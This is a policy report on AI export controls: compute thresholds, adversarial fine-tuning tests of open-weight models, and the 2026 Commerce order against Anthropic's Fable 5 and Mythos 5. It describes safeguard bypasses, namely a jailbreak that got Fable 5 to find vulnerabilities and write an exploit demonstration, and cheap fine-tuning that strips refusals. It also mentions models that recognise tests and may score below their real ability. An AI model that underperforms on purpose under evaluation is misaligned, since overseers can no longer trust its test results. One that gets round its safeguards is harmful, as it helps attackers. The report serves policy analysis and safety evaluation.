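The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check. They left out distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, because part of the compute behind a distilled model went into training its teacher. This omission matters for export control because a small distilled model can have abilities that depend on its teacher's compute, while its own operation count may be far below the threshold.

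None of these figures measures hacking. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Ho and colleagues found that some models write code better or worse than their general score predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better than predicted on a test of fixing real software. Cyber work depends heavily on code, so two models with equal compute and equal general scores could differ considerably in how much they help an attacker.

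### Computation after training

An attacker can also get more out of a model by running it for longer. If a model wrote a working exploit for a certain flaw in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 99.4 per cent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model often repeats its mistakes. But repeated attempts work unusually well for hacking, because the attacker can immediately test each exploit on a copy of the target.

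These extra attempts take little compute compared with training. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to process each token, so an attacker who used it to process a billion tokens would need about 8 × 10^20 operations. That is less than one forty-thousandth of the model's training compute, and none of it counts towards a training-compute threshold.

A model's cyber capability also depends on the software around it, which developers call scaffolding. Scaffolding lets a model run commands, read error messages, use a debugger, keep notes over a long task and hand parts of the work to other copies of itself. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts for agents with little tuning and for agents whose builders had optimised their scaffolding, tools and prompts. One of its three benchmarks was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

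Someone who receives a model's weights can keep improving the software used with the model for years, but its training compute was fixed when the developer finished training it. A model that officials rightly considered harmless at export may therefore become more useful to an attacker later, even if its weights never change.

### The case for a first filter

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, though much of this criticism assumes that the threshold alone must identify the dangerous ones. There are thousands of models, too many to test them all for hacking ability. A threshold rules out most of them with little effort, before anyone argues about test results. It also works for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

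The threshold can still work as a filter if it includes some harmless models. A large weather-forecasting model might exceed it without being able to hack anything, and its developer would lose a few days to testing. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, which is a reason to set the threshold low and lower it regularly. Legislators in California expected to revisit their threshold, and *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future.

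Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress. The lower threshold would cover a model like Llama 3.1 405B but, by the estimates above, still none of the three Chinese models.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that a limit of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure put most of the year's Claude models at less than a tenth of the 10^27 figure. Sacks's point about smaller developers is stronger, but how strong depends on what the threshold triggers. Requiring a standard hacking test would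 burden them much less than requiring a licence for every export.

### Licensing by measured ability

The alternative is to require a licence when a model shows a stated level of hacking ability. BIS might control the weights of any model that can take over a simulated company network within a set budget. Such a rule would cover a small model that specialised training had made good at hacking, but not a huge one that was poor at it. It would also not go out of date each time someone found a more efficient way to train.

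Developers already make some of their own decisions this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A threshold based on harm is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to apply than a score on a hacking test, because officials would have to predict what attackers would do with the model and how well their targets would be defended.

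A company that fails a test has a strong incentive to dispute the result. Scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffolding and how much compute the testers allow, so a developer and a government could test the same model and disagree in good faith. BIS would have to specify these conditions in the rule and update them as attackers' methods improved. A developer could also test half-heartedly. Kaplan argues that a company can't easily understate its models' general capability, since it would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. This argument is weaker for hacking, because most customers would not notice if a model became worse at writing exploits.

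Test results also come late. A company may spend heavily on a model it plans to publish and learn only afterwards that it needs a licence. This delay is a smaller problem for an export control than for a rule on training, because export happens after training anyway. However, thieves can copy the weights before the tests are finished.

Pretraining loss would give an earlier signal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for forecasting, but objects that it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and that a developer could make it look worse at almost no commercial cost. He would keep it as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model. For cyber controls, officials might use a low loss to decide when to prepare a test, but it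 would be a poor reason to refuse a licence.

Models that recognise a test are harder to evaluate. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, Fable 5.2 behaved best but also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, which Kaplan concedes makes the good result less certain. Those audits looked for misbehaviour, not hacking skill, but a model that recognised a cyber test could hold back and score below its real ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of their own staff. These evaluators could check whether a model hacks better in ordinary internal work than in tests.

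If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers also have to measure what the model could do after an attacker modified it. A low score may only mean that the model refused tasks, which any downloader can change, or that it needed a little more training to bring out its skills.

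## Testing open-weight models by adversarial fine-tuning, from August 2025

A developer planning to publish a model's weights has to consider what the model could do after other people retrain it. Many developers have instead reported how often the finished model refuses dangerous requests, which is easier to measure. A refusal rate reveals little about the risk of a release because other people can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that this may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the developer has hardened the model against it.

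In adversarial fine-tuning, testers retrain a model before release the way an attacker might. They train it to stop refusing and, in fuller versions of the test, to get better at a dangerous task such as hacking. Then they measure what it can do. Ordinary tests show only that a model is at least as capable as its scores suggest. Retraining gives a better idea of how much more an attacker could get out of it, though a better attacker might still go further.

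### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The larger model has 117 billion weights and fits on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained a nearly final version of this model to test whether an attacker could raise it to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI's term for capability that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

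OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They excluded states and companies that could build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. But the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, so they were probably more skilled than most real attackers.

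The researchers trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use standard security tools and browse the web, except for sites containing solutions. The researchers then tested it on professional-level challenges kept out of its training and on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link several steps together.

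On the professional challenges, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model. No model completed any of the cyber ranges unaided. The study and the model card conflict on whether any model succeeded with hints.

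Removing refusals made no difference in the cyber tests because the original model had never refused them. Web access also helped little, because the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases and browsing produced helpful information in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills, so a small amount of extra training on hacking exercises had little effect.

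Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of getting more out of the model, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could gain by persistence, using this formula for the share of challenges solved within *k* attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, and α allows for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, so a model with a 5 per cent chance each time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 99.4 per cent if all 100 were independent.

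The researchers fitted the formula to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might manage that many, but on a live network so many failed attempts would make it hard to stay hidden.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open models only on biology. They tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers, and on most biology tests at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, a good closed model. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, but that does not show whether it was better at hacking than models anyone could already download.

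OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in either field, and the company published the weights.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, who studies hacking by AI agents. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined an urgent request to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests because it had already tried some scaffolding and expected little further gain.

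METR (2025) published its own account under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. OpenAI had limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and the reviewers did not consider whether it should release the weights. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed METR's six most urgent recommendations. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through a "holistic process" and had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them with METR. The reviewers could therefore not assess how close the retrained model came to OpenAI's limit, although they could comment on how it had been retrained.

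The findings about capability are now mostly out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated every model they evaluated clearly below High in cybersecurity. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Open models have also improved, and Lawfare calls them extremely useful for orchestrating offensive cyber tasks.

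The finding that cyber training added little to gpt-oss may not hold for current models. The 2025 model failed mostly because it handled long tasks badly. Current models handle them much better, so specialised training might add more to their cyber capability.

### Who has run such tests since

Few developers had followed OpenAI in publishing adversarial fine-tuning tests by late 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documents for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Only the gpt-oss documents reported a test of how attackers might modify the model. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

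The clearest case in 2026 is Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines published on 15 July. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes retraining Inkling and its smaller sibling, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The company found that the retrained versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, tested Inkling on the same subjects before release.

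This was a narrower test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to hack better, and it gives no scores for the retrained versions. Its conclusion is still plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open model when it appeared. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 82.7 per cent for the open model GLM 5.2, although that benchmark tests general skill at a computer's command line rather than hacking.

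In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta chose not to test adversarial fine-tuning of Code World Model, its open coding model with 32 billion weights, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It accepted that a fuller assessment would include such fine-tuning and said it planned to try it in future. The model solved 10 of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, while three other open models solved between 7 and 11.

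Meta's assumption is weak because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, users without the skill to modify a model can download a version that a professional team has already stripped of its safeguards. Meta's results also show why retraining matters. In some exercises, gpt-oss gave general advice instead of attacking the target, which Meta thought might be a mild refusal.

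Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote that framework with Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance. They call testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations. The description does not specify whether those evaluations included retraining.

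It is also unclear whether government institutes have adopted the method. Government evaluations of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 tested the models as released and did not measure what further training could add. Forkast reports an assessment in which Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits without objecting, so removing its refusals might add little. Training it on hacking tasks and measuring the improvement would be a more useful test.

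### Attackers with more money, skill or time

The results of such a test depend on the attacker the testers imagine. OpenAI's researchers were highly skilled, but their training set was small and contained no real zero-days, and they used fairly simple scaffolding. METR noted that the threat model excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Similarly, a cybersecurity company might publish a model it had trained to find flaws in its customers' software.

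*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers profile possible attackers before releasing a model. This would at least make their assumptions about attackers explicit. But a published model is available to every attacker, so the developer has to plan for the most capable one who might plausibly want to use it.

Results also vary with the training data and settings, and there are many other ways to modify a model. Testing every combination would cost too much, so a failure to make a model dangerous may only mean that the testers missed a method that would have worked.

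The result also gets out of date. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that researchers are getting better at finding software flaws with open models, even those weaker than the best closed ones. The developer can repeat the test a year later, but it can't withdraw the released weights if the result has changed.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta all justified their releases partly by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing tools. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, publishing another one adds little to what they can do.

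But every release changes the standard for the next. In SecureBio's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model then available for comparison. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. This made the release of gpt-oss look less significant, although the model had not become any safer. Meta later included gpt-oss among the models it used to justify releasing its own.

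Small increases can add up. If developers treat a gain of two percentage points over the best open model as immaterial, fifteen releases in a row could raise the best open score by 30 points without any of them failing the test. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Existing models can also help developers build new ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training. Inkling's published comparisons also included Kimi K2.5. An open release can therefore make later models stronger and make them look less risky by comparison.

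Supporters of the marginal measure can reply that a developer controls only its own release. Withholding a model does not remove the others from the internet, and it deprives defenders of a useful tool they may want to study or run on their own systems. If a model adds nothing to what attackers can do, publishing it can't contribute to a gradual rise in risk. The example of the 15 releases is a reason for developers to count small increases, but not to ignore what is already available.

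This reply is convincing for a single developer that can't influence the others, but less so for a government that can regulate several developers, because its rules partly determine what they release in future. The government could judge each model against the open models available on a fixed date, or set an absolute limit on hacking ability. BIS's 2025 rule did neither, since its threshold for closed models rose with the best open model.

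Models with equal test scores can also pose different risks. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. Many more people could use a small model that matched a large one at hacking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats matching benchmark scores as only one input to a release decision. It proposes that reviewers name the groups a release would affect, list the substitutes each already has, and estimate how much the new model would add for each group. A small model might add nothing for a large criminal group that already runs the best open models, but it could make a real difference to someone with one laptop.

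A fair comparison also requires treating the old and new models similarly. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not its competitors, so they probably overstated how much the new model added in biology. That error makes a company more cautious about publishing, but it might lead a regulator to block a model no more dangerous than those already available.

### Whether an export licence could rest on such a test

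If BIS required a licence for publishing the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities, it would need a test that accounted for retraining. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, recommends that before releasing a model's weights, developers test how well its safeguards resist removal. For a licence, it would be safer to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards and to measure what the model can do without them.

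Common rules would be better than letting each company decide which models to release openly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want a developer to open a model only when there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate its risks. This standard is stricter than marginal risk because a developer could not meet it just by pointing to equally dangerous models.

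BIS would have to specify the hypothetical attacker's budget and training data, which OpenAI chose for itself, as well as the usual conditions of a hacking test. BIS would also need testers with access to the weights and considerable computing power.

According to CTC Sentinel (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for developers to prepare a model for them, but also harder for a company refused a licence to challenge the result in court.

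The test would give stronger grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one. If testers turned a model into a capable attacker for two million dollars, officials would have direct evidence that someone else could do the same. If the testers failed, a richer or more inventive group might still succeed after the weights were published, when the government could no longer recall them. BIS could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level of hacking ability it feared, but it would then block some harmless models. It could also let a developer whose model fell just above the limit offer fine-tuning on its own servers instead of publishing the weights.

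## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Officials feared that the models could help foreign attackers break into computer systems, but they had published no test that the models had failed. Anthropic kept the weights and sold access to the models, so the order restricted hosted access, which the AI Diffusion Rule had not covered. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first export control the United States had enforced against access to an AI model. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days.

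### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and the executive order

Anthropic finished its Claude Mythos Preview model in spring 2026 and judged it too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. In April the company gave access only to a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies and to the US government, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. They used it for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and the model found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades.

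On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) adds that both cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview.

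The two models had the same underlying abilities, so much depended on Fable's safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful cyber work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would reach only harmless material. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. At launch, it had said that probably no developer could make a model that resists every "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.

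A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified benchmarks to decide which models had enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models".

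The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licensing or permit system for new models. Ten days later, Commerce sent a letter imposing a licence requirement on two of them. This did not breach the order, which also left agencies' existing legal powers untouched, but a developer reading the order would not have expected it. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval to deploy the model, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

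### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It covered sending either model abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The same day, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

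HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the models were unavailable worldwide by midnight.

Access returned in two stages. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

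| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

By the last entry, Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on when other partners, including foreign ones, could have access. Officials had kept some influence over who could use the model after giving up legal control.

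### Whether the bypass justified a shutdown

The government made its case mostly through letters and unofficial accounts. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein summarises Sacks as saying that the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable and that the export control was a reluctant last resort.

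Anthropic's description of the model lends this some support. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. If only safeguards keep the public from such a model, and someone has just bypassed one, officials have reason to act before they know how serious the bypass is, because they can restore access later but cannot undo a successful attack.

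Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow. It gave the tasks in the Amazon report to weaker models and found that several, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese family of open-weight models, so the comparison suggests that a foreign intelligence service could have obtained the same results without using Fable. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

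The comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible, because Amazon's researchers could report only what they had tried and Anthropic ran the comparison itself. The government was better placed to settle the matter but published no evaluation of its own. Anthropic says, however, that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

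Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Finding flaws in code is everyday defensive work, and the order took a strong tool away from defenders. It most directly affected the vetted defenders who had been using Mythos 5 with the government's knowledge. They lost access even though the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. Commerce restored access to these defenders first, or at least to the American ones.

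Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight ones that remained in public use. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked whether the department had tested all the models to the same standard. The question about other models raises the foreign availability problem again. If attackers could download a model that gave them comparable help, the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

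### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The company made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before a broad release.
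- It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all developers of the most capable models.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A scale like this could give officials a stated reason for acting or holding back, which the June letter lacked, though companies that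 sell the models are writing the first version.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", as quoted by LegalFix. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

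But the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" of the same section, which calls for an interagency process to identify such technology, with a period for public comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this process. As Congress wrote the clause, identification comes first, and an interim control saves time only afterwards. This weakens a possible defense of the order, that interim controls exist for dangers too urgent to wait for the process.

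The second provision, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under it, BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. BIS normally refuses these licence applications, so in practice the requirement amounts to a ban.

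Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to use those grounds for a requirement covering every foreign person in the world. The usual is-informed letter is much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes earlier letters that restricted sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

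The word "diversion" in the provision gives the government some basis for restricting exports to France, since an item sent there can be passed on to Russia. This argument is stronger for weights than for subscriptions, because a French company that held the weights could pass on a complete copy, while a French subscriber to Fable could pass on only an account or the model's answers. However, a Russian officer could pose as a French subscriber, since Anthropic was not verifying subscribers' nationality.

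### Remote access as an export

Both provisions require an export, a re-export or a transfer of an item. Fable's users sent text to a server and got text back, but they never received the model. For years, BIS had advised companies that this kind of access did not count as an export of the software on the server.

In its first opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. According to a summary by DeButts (2014), BIS added in 2011 that a cloud company's foreign technicians could maintain its servers without causing a deemed export of the customer data stored there.

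The third opinion comes closest to the case of an AI model. A company asked about programs that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered that "there is no export of software". Some foreign governments could therefore freely use encryption programs that they would have needed a licence to receive, as long as the software stayed in the United States.

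The 2014 opinion allowed, however, that such a service might still export *technology*, meaning technical information. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could qualify if they contain information needed to develop or use something the EAR control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. An order based on this theory would have had to name the controlled items and the kinds of answer that helped with them, but Lutnick's letter named only the two models.

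The letter also relied on the deemed-export rule for foreign nationals in the United States, which covers a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Commerce might answer that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The article replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

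That reply is persuasive on the law as it stood, though distillation may be the more serious leak in practice. The article's other suggestion, that Fable might fall outside the EAR as published software, is weaker because Anthropic had not given anyone a copy.

The deemed-export theory is strongest when applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom handle the weights directly. Before the exemption of 26 June restored their access, Rozenshtein noted that these engineers were also among the people best able to repair the safeguards.

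Congress seems to have thought that Commerce lacked power over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been largely unnecessary if the EAR already covered such access. Commerce could not have relied on the unenforced ECCN 4E091 either, since it had never applied to hosted access. Mayer Brown proposes that BIS instead publish the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer could then see whether its model was covered.

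### The lawsuit and the July hearing

Anthropic objected to the order in public but did not challenge it in court. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), was that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has exempted from a related sanctions law.

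A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the suit after its access returned. Its lawyer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. The case ended without a ruling on whether remote access is an export. Short orders are hard to challenge because the government can withdraw one before a judge reaches the merits and then issue another.

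In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He may be right about most such letters, but that does not answer the objection under section 4817, which requires an interagency process to identify the technology, whatever form the control then takes.

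Members also asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said CAISI, which is outside his bureau, had done that evaluation. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. A Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

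### Cutting off a hosted model by nationality

R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. In June, that chokepoint was the servers holding the weights, which Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. No customer had a copy, so the two models became unavailable worldwide within hours, and the government could reverse the decision when it changed its mind. Neither the shutdown nor the reversal would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights.

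The order's rule against use by foreign persons also shut out Americans, because Anthropic had no way to tell the two groups apart. The EAR define a foreign person broadly enough to include nearly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with companies incorporated abroad. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States and cut off Americans travelling abroad. To comply precisely, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or residence from a customer base it put at hundreds of millions of people, and that Friday evening it had no system for collecting that proof. HSF Kramer notes that the company later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

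Licence Exception ACE is more selective than the June order. It lets a German bank receive a penetration-testing tool without a licence, but in June the same bank could not ask Fable to check its code. The exemption of 26 June moved towards ACE's approach by naming trusted organisations and letting their foreign employees work with Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore had to know which institution an account belonged to, rather than where each person was born. This is practical for a hundred organisations, but for a product on general sale it would mean restricting the most capable version to vetted customers and relying on safeguards for everyone else, which is roughly what Anthropic was doing on 11 June.

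### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, under closer government supervision and without any public order. On 26 June it said that it had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, was releasing it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards broader availability in the following weeks. By 18 July, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) was describing one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as competing for Fable's subscribers, so the restricted stage apparently lasted about three weeks at most.

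This was close to the procedure in the June executive order, which agencies had not yet finished designing. They had until 1 August to set up the classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research service warned that the process would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. Fable's history raises another concern, because officials had tested it before its release and still ordered it off the market three days later.

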